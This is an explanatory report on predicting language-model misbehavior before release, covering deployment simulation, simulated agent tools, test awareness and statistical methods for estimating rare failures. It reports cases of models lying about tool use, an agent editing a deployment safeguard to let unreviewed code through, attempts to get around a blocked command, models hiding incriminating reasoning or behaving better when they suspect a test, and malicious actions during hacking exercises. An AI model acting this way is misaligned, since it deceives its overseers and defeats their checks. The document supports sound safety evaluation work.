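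Bouke notes that a United Nations scientific panel has called for the kind of incident reporting already used in aviation and medicine. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and prompt reporting can protect a pilot from some penalties. A similar channel could let an engineer at an AI company report a near miss without exposing the company's data or risking their career.

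Such a channel would not supply failure rates. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says its voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs or whether it is becoming more common. Aviation accident rates come instead from investigating crashes and counting flights. AI companies rarely publish the equivalent count, the number of runs, although they could release it by model and type of use without revealing any transcript contents.

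## OpenAI's simulation of a model's deployment before release

OpenAI's monitor can raise an alert about an agent only after the agent has misbehaved. In June 2026, the company published a method called deployment simulation, which forecasts misbehavior before a new model is released. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations that people had with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies.

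Simulation avoids some weaknesses of an ordinary deployment log. The developer always knows how many replies it generated. Bad replies never reach a user, so they can't cause harm that would erase the record of them. Simulation also provides evidence about the new model before it has a deployment log.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave in ChatGPT while people are still using GPT-5.2. It picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, cuts off each conversation after the chosen message, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply.

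An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI adds any important ones to its list and finalizes the grading instructions for each kind. A language model then grades every reply. If it flags 25 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. Once GPT-5.4 is in use, OpenAI grades a sample of its real replies the same way and compares the resulting rates with the forecasts. Each simulation covers a single reply, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

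The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished work.

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the coding agent Codex, and software that outside developers build on OpenAI's models. They also left out Temporary Chats, which people may choose when a subject is sensitive, and conversations with file attachments. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence about some of the settings where a model could do the most damage, such as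 a company's own computer systems.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI also tests new models on difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

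Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts involved extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so they could not show a change. Excluding extremism, the simulation got nine of ten changes right and the prompts got seven. The simulation also got all three changes in extremism right, but on little evidence. Its estimate for extremism rose from 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 1.3 for GPT-5.4. The researchers add half a case to every count to avoid rates of zero, so in a sample of about 200,000 replies, this would be an increase from one flagged reply to two.

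The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
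|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while pretending to search the web. It predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate tripled, and the forecast was 21 times too low. The five largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

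Across all three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

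Williams and colleagues tested the simulation against that same assumption and found no overall advantage. They scored each forecast p by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where N is the number of real replies in the sample and K is the number flagged. This is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, per reply, so a lower score is better. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average was slightly worse. Fabricated facts alone tipped the balance, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the grader for that category is less precise.

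Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to the real rate than an assumption of no change did in eight of 11 cases. Where rates changed less, it came closer in only three of nine. But nobody knows before release which rates will change. Dividing the results this way also favors the simulation in the first group, because an assumption of no change is bound to be wrong there by a factor of at least 1.5.

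Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release. Those forecasts did not significantly beat either predictions from the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts at first clearly beat the predictions from the difficult prompts, but the researchers then found that a mistake of theirs had weakened those predictions. Correcting it left a borderline result (p = 0.047), which they say should not count as confirmation.

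The search for unlisted misbehavior has been tested less. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misbehavior that the researchers knew of in these releases, and they found that an audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new, and they concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. Misbehavior at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and they assumed that the audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times. Their only evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

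### Unfaithful surroundings and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example if a search tool behaves differently. It can also be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, using real conversations people had with it.

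Let R be GPT-5.4's real rate of some misbehavior, S its simulated rate on its own conversations, and F the original forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations. Then

F/R = (S/R) × (F/S).

S/R measures the error from the surroundings, because the model and the mix of conversations are the same for S and R. F/S measures the error from the changed conversations. The two errors can partly cancel. For example, if R is 20 per 100,000, S is 10 and F is 15, the surroundings halve the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, so the forecast is only 25% too low.

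Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real surroundings. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. In the GPT-5.6 card, simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 differed by a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for other misbehavior.

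This is encouraging, but the move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 only modestly changed what people could ask a model to do. A release that gave the model new abilities could change conversations much more. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate also varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to its instructions may explain part of this. The researchers now think it may be better to use only the most recent conversations.

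A forecast is also more useful if people can check it later. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on files, servers and websites outside the conversation. Connecting an unreleased agent to real ones could cause the harm OpenAI is trying to predict. The simulation therefore uses a second language model to make up the result of each command.

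Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. To measure realism, they showed a judge, also a language model, the real continuation of a session beside a simulated one. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result
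- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the judge picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But the simulator and the judge were both GPT-5.4, and a different judge might detect other flaws. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the rate was 42% in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% in tests of GPT-6 Astra.

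Some evidence suggests that the forecasts are useful. The simulation predicted that seriously unwanted actions would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' sessions. But some of the simulated sessions came from employees' use of an almost finished GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on an older model's log.

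A simulator that is realistic for routine commands may still be wrong about dangerous ones. The original session helps less when the new agent does something the old one did not. Suppose an agent finds an old password and tries it on a live database. If nobody has tried that before, the simulator has no record of whether the password works, and its response may be wrong. Simulation can show how often agents attempt something forbidden, but it is much weaker evidence about how often they would succeed. Anthropic's agents broke into real systems because of a configuration error, and a simulator that lacked information about such an error could not reproduce its effects.

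OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 Codex tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73, but neither received a top-level flag. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a safeguard allowed only code from a project's main branch to go live, and Astra edited the safeguard to make an exception for unreviewed code.

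With no top-level flags, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on Astra's rate of top-level cases, even if the grader never misses one. At that rate, 30 million tasks would include about 1,660 such cases.

The drop from 73 serious flags to 34 may also overstate the improvement. The grader relies on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating. If the grader recognized half as large a share of Astra's serious misbehavior as of Sol's, the number of flags would halve without any change in behavior. Some of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests where the actions themselves reveal a failure. In one test, after an automatic reviewer blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did.

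### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects 99% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.01%, which is 100 times too low. If it suspects only 5% of them, the measured rate will be 0.95%.

Real conversations have few of the features that identify a test, such as exam-style questions. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's signs of suspicion in real use, simulated use and a set of tests for scheming.

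| Sign of suspicion | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The model reasons about how it is graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

The simulation is much closer to real use than the tests. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations here. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation that its predecessor began, and the change in style could be a clue that the conversation is simulated.

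The slightly lower rates in simulation may be a sign of imperfect realism. A reply to a question about the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that models often become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. Its writer thinks this is why models were less suspicious in simulations that did not use simulated tools.

The results for coding agents are less reassuring. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI gives less weight to the last figure because the original sessions came from several models. When it repeated its comparison of serious flags using only tasks where neither model had voiced suspicion, Astra still received 57% fewer than Sol. But this check covers only suspicions that the models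 wrote down.

Models may come to suspect they are being tested without being trained to. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied an earlier model, o3, during training meant to improve its abilities. This training included no alignment tasks, yet the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test, where o3 could falsify a log, reasoning about grading and oversight later fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not tell whether o3 had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it.

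Schoen and Nitishinskaya also worry that a model might behave well only where it expects to be watched, and misbehave where privacy makes records less likely. The ChatGPT simulations leave out Temporary Chats, which are an obvious place to look for this.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also act more recklessly. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Language models simulated everything Astra could reach. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know whether it would have acted the same way without that suspicion.

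### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI can run the full method on its models, because outsiders cannot see ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI has tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT.

Williams and colleagues' forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 when they used 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

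The public data worked least well for misbehavior involving tools and longer tasks. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across eight categories, six of which involve tools or longer tasks. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

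Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Anthropic researchers had tested 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about behavior when the stakes are high or because common mistakes dominate both rankings. If common mistakes dominate, we can learn little about rare disasters from either ranking.

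### A failure once in 10 million conversations

Williams and colleagues accept that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

A test would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A service that handled a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at behaviors that occur about once in 200,000 messages, which is a far higher rate.

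When a simulation finds no cases, its forecast is still above zero because the Jeffreys prior adds half a case to every count. For a million replies, the forecast is one in two million, which is five times the true rate in the example. It would be the same if the failure were impossible, because it depends only on the prior and the number of replies.

Running more simulations makes a rare failure more likely to appear, but the grader also has to detect it. A single reply may not show the harm, as when the coding assistant's backup skipped the customer database.

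Running more simulations does not help with situations missing from the old log. Each logged conversation contains the old model's replies, so it can only reach situations that model led to. For example, if an old agent always got stuck before deploying a program, none of its sessions would reach the point where an agent holds the passwords to a live system. A simulation that starts from those sessions may not show what a more capable agent would do there. People may also not have asked the old model for things they knew it could not do. And if an earlier disaster destroyed the record of a session, no simulation can start from that session.

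Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to produce misbehavior and then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling. They add that even this would not be enough if a new ability created dangers that old conversations do not bring out, and they recommend other tests aimed at rare and severe risks.

The UK institute's exercises are one such test, because they readily produced a kind of attack that is hard to find in everyday work. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked in only two of 500 runs. Neither result is the attack rate in real use, which also depends on how often agents have a very hard task, unclear instructions and an open internet connection.

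## Estimating language model failures too rare to appear in tests

Simulated deployments like OpenAI's count bad replies, so they can miss very rare failures. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a message that got an acceptable reply might have gotten a disastrous one. If one message has a 1% chance of getting a disastrous reply and another has no chance, both will probably get acceptable replies and look equally safe. A developer who measures each message's chance of getting a disastrous reply can learn about failures that have not happened yet.

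### Inputs that could have drawn a failure

The *elicitation probability* of an input is the chance that a model produces a given behavior in a single response to it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses it to forecast failures across far more inputs than a developer can test.

For some behaviors, a developer can measure the chance of a bad reply without generating one. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful sentence gives the chance that the model would write that sentence, even if the chance is one in a billion.

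Most inputs have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few largest. A bigger set of inputs will contain more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of inputs. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms, so that a higher score means a more dangerous input. If one input in n scores ψ or more, they assume that at the dangerous end

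log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger n. Converting a score back gives p = e^(−e^(−ψ)), which always lies between 0 and 1, so the line can't produce an impossible forecast.

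Here is an invented case, with a line through two points instead of ten.

| Inputs | Elicitation probability they reach | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.63 | Test |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Test |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.22% | −1.81 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | −1.41 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs raises the score by 0.41, which divides the exponent of p by 1.5. The test probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the next two are 10^(−2.67) and 10^(−1.78) (1.7%).

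If the developer had drawn one output for each of 1,000 test inputs, there would have been a 99.9% chance that all of them were safe. Extrapolating the line gives about a 12% chance of at least one failure across 100,000 inputs with one output each. With 1,000 safe outputs, the 3/n rule could rule out only rates above about 300 failures per 100,000. The forecast from the line is much more precise, but it depends on the line continuing past the inputs that the developer tested.

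### How well the line held

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for dangerous technical information about each of 19 substances. They measured how likely several older Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to each request. They then used a small set of requests to forecast the highest of these probabilities in a larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

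Across all combinations of model and sample size, 72% of forecasts were off by no more than a factor of ten. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were so small, however, that a forecast could miss by this much and still correctly imply that the failure was unlikely.

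In a safety forecast, overestimating the risk is usually better than underestimating it. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

In a more realistic test, any reply containing a telltale keyword counted as harmful. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the most dangerous request would get a harmful reply more than half the time.

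They also studied instructions like those businesses use to set up an assistant. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and forecast the highest probability of an unwanted answer under any of the instructions. When no instruction in the test set made the unwanted answer the more probable one, their forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

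All these forecasts assume that the inputs in real use resemble those in the test and differ only in number. That may not hold, because attackers adapt when a request fails and users try new things as models improve. The top ten scores can also miss a separate kind of failure. Suppose one input in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of not including the phrase, and it can't be detected from the other inputs' scores.

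Elicitation probabilities can still recover some of the information lost when a log keeps only the runs that didn't fail. If a failure deletes its own record, an input with elicitation probability p stays in the log with probability 1 − p. Nearly all inputs with a probability of one in 10,000 therefore remain, so the line fitted to them hardly changes, and extending it gives an estimate for the more dangerous inputs that are missing. This works only if elicitation probabilities rise gradually from the safer inputs to the most dangerous ones. Inputs that cause a failure every time are all missing from the log, and they may not lie on the line.

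Jones and colleagues suggest that developers also track the highest elicitation probability during live use. A rising maximum would be a sign that the model was getting closer to a failure, even while every output was still safe.

### Sampling from a more dangerous model

The probability of one specific sentence is easy to compute, but a model can word the same harmful advice in countless ways. Estimating the total probability by sampling takes a great many outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they instead sampled its tokens at random and drew 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

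That took more than three million replies from one model, and another AI model judged them. With so many replies, rare grading errors matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one.

To reduce the number of replies, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model so that it fails more often, draw outputs from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. Let P(x) be the probability that the real model produces the output x, and let Q(x) be the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. The real model's chance of producing a harmful output is

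Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x),

where both sums run over all possible outputs. The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's outputs, in which a harmful output counts as its weight, P(x)/Q(x), and a harmless one as zero. The two sides are equal as long as the altered model can produce every harmful output that the real one can.

Suppose the real model can fail in only two ways, A and B, with a total probability of one in 10,000. The table compares two altered models.

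| Failure | Real model | Altered model 1 | Weight | Altered model 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| B | 8 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.0002 | 1 in 100,000 | 8 |

About 250 of 500 outputs from altered model 1 are failures, and each has a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is

250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001,

which is correct. The real model would produce no failures in 500 outputs 95% of the time.

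Angell and colleagues make their altered models by *steering*. They find a direction in the model's internal signals that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then weaken the signal along it so that the model refuses less. With 500 outputs, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than plain sampling.

The check on the rarest failures was weak. It compared the estimates with 10,000 ordinary outputs per request, in which a one-in-10,000 failure would occur once on average and not at all 37% of the time. It also left out requests with no observed failures. The method may work for rarer failures, but this check could not confirm that.

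### When the weights mislead

Altered model 2 in the table produces failures just as often as altered model 1, but almost all of them are of type A. In 99.5% of samples of 500, B does not appear at all. The estimate is then

250 × 0.00004 / 500 = 0.00002,

a fifth of the true risk. In the remaining 0.5% of samples, a single B adds 8/500, or 0.016, which makes the estimate about 160 times too high. The estimates are correct on average over a huge number of repetitions. But a developer who repeated the test ten times would most probably get ten similar answers, all of them five times too low. The agreement would be reassuring for the wrong reason, since every sample had missed the same failure.

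Long outputs make this harder to avoid, because the weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the real model makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the altered model does, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. Stronger steering produces more failures but also larger mismatches. Angell and colleagues therefore sometimes switch back to the real model after the first few tokens, so that every later ratio is exactly 1. They also blend the two models' next-token probabilities, and they choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point automatically.

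Each estimate applies only to one exact input. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and small differences in wording often changed the risk by several powers of ten. For one hateful request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording. A developer who measured only the original wording would have concluded that the model was safe on this subject.

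The team then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%. The forecasts were close to the measured values, but the test was easy because the team split the rewordings at random. Most of the other 70% were therefore new versions of requests that also appeared in the first group.

The method is harder to apply to conversations and agents. In a conversation with several turns, the user's messages cancel out of the weight, because a given message is equally probable after the same exchange with either model. But developers still need a source for those messages, and they can't expose real users to a deliberately unsafe model, so Angell and colleagues propose a simulated user. An agent would also need simulated tools, and each extra turn would make the weights more uneven.

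### Reaching rarer failures

Steering requires examples of harmful and harmless inputs or outputs, which may not exist for a failure that nobody has seen. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead retrain the model in small steps. At each step, they draw 128 outputs from the current version and adjust its parameters to make the failure more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty increases if the weights used to correct the estimate become too uneven.

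Their method needs a signal that points towards the failure. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, training could favor outputs containing the delete command. Some of those attempts would fail for lack of permission, which wastes samples but does not bias the result. A signal that covered only some ways to delete data would be worse, since it could leave the others unsampled, as with failure B above. Yang and colleagues point out that evenly spread weights in a sample cannot prove that the sample includes every important route to failure.

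Tests of the method used two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, and artificial events such as the word "Sorceress" appearing within 50 tokens of "Once upon a time". This event is not a catastrophe, but its true probability can be calculated from the model's next-token probabilities. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method typically needed about 1,100 outputs to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. The method also worked for events with probabilities near one in a billion.

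Training uses another 38,400 outputs for each event, so the method is inefficient when failures are common. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, it took about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling. It also reduced computation less when three words could appear in any order than when their order was fixed. The largest reductions may therefore not carry over to real failures, which can usually happen in many ways.

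Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered. They generate many outputs at once, pausing every few tokens to copy the ones that look risky and drop some of the others. Suppose 100 partial outputs each represent 1% of the probability, and two look risky. The method might replace the 100 with 50 copies of the risky ones and 50 of the rest. Each risky copy then represents 2%/50 = 0.04%, and each of the others represents 98%/50 = 1.96%. If five of the risky copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated risk is 5 × 0.04% = 0.2%.

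The estimate is correct on average however the developer groups the partial outputs, but poor grouping makes it vary more from run to run. For one story opening, a tiny model wrote a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 tries. The best version of the method, which grouped outputs by the model's internal signals and later by their toxicity, was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. A version that used toxicity scores throughout was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic. Even the best version's estimates typically varied from run to run by more than the true probability.

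For three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates were off by 14% to 26% on average, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. These failures had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so they were not very rare. A clearer advantage is that a developer can reuse the outputs after broadening the definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity, the versions of their method that used internal signals stayed within 3% of the true value. Two methods that draw from altered distributions gave estimates that were 16% to 20% too low after a small change in the threshold and about 60% too low after the largest one. Those methods had concentrated on the worst stories and seldom produced the milder ones that now counted as toxic.

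Outsiders can't steer or retrain a commercial model, or read its internal signals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only its replies. They turn random numbers into prompts, grade how severe the replies are, and keep the worst tenth. They then explore variations of the prompts that led to those replies and repeat the process with a higher threshold. In one test they looked for replies of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and the estimated probability was

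0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%,

where 0.335 is the share of the last group that reached 20,000 tokens. This took 3,700 prompts, from which plain sampling would have produced about one such reply.

The method depends on severity increasing by degrees. A reply can get steadily longer, but an agent may show no intermediate signs before it deletes a database. The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens, and changing the model that supplied the tokens sometimes changed the estimate by a factor of up to about 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and caution against reading them as failure rates in real use.

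### How much of real use is missing from the log

However precisely a developer measures the risk of known inputs, people may use the system in situations that the log does not contain. *Good-Turing estimation*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how often this will happen. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine learning systems. If a log contains n runs, and f₁ situations appear in it exactly once, the share of future runs in situations that have not yet appeared is about

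f₁ / n.

If 300 situations appear exactly once in a log of 10,000 runs, about 3% of future runs will be in situations new to the log.

To see why, take one run out of the log at random and treat it as the next run to arrive. Its situation is new to the remaining log only if it appeared exactly once, and the chance of picking such a run is f₁/n. The same result follows from the probabilities. A situation with probability p is absent from n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected share of use in unseen situations is

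Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a log contains n independent runs, and each situation has its own probability p of occurring in a given run. The expected number of situations seen exactly once is Σ np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, where the sum is over all situations. Dividing by n gives Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. When the log is large, this is almost the same as Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that the next run presents a situation not yet in the log.

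A small unseen share can still account for most of the risk. Pal and colleagues divide a system's accuracy into its accuracy in well-covered and poorly covered situations, and the same sum works for failures. If the risk is one in 100,000 in logged situations and one in 100 in the 3% that are new, the total is

0.97 × 0.00001 + 0.03 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03%,

nearly all of it from the new situations. The Good-Turing estimate supplies only the 3%. The developer has to get the one in 100 from somewhere else.

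The answer also depends on what counts as a separate situation. Pal and colleagues examined 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting them by activity gave 14 situations, and adding the wearer's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. Finer distinctions leave fewer examples of each situation, so a larger share of use is poorly covered. They report that with very fine distinctions, about 95% of use falls in situations with fewer than five examples, both for motion sensors and for a set of 275 hospital admissions. This is not a Good-Turing estimate, because they calculated it from raw frequencies, which give unseen situations a probability of zero.

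Good-Turing estimation assumes that the log is a random sample of real use, so it fails if disastrous situations cannot enter the log. Suppose that an operator launches 10,100 robots and 100 of them meet conditions that always destroy both the robot and its record. The other 10,000 return, and 300 of their situations appear exactly once. The estimate is still 3%, although the true unseen share is about 4%. In general, if a share d of launches meets conditions that always erase the record, and u is the Good-Turing estimate from the surviving log, the true unseen share is about

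d + (1 − d)u.

The log contains no information about d, for the same reason that a survivors-only log is equally likely at every level of risk. Collecting more records makes the error harder to notice. As familiar situations repeat, fewer appear only once, so u falls towards zero while d does not change.

The operator can avoid some of this by recording each robot's task, route and weather on a separate server before it leaves. Good-Turing estimation then works for anything known at launch, whether or not the robot returns. The robot would have to send a record of any conditions that arise during the run, such as a patch of muddy water, before they destroyed it.
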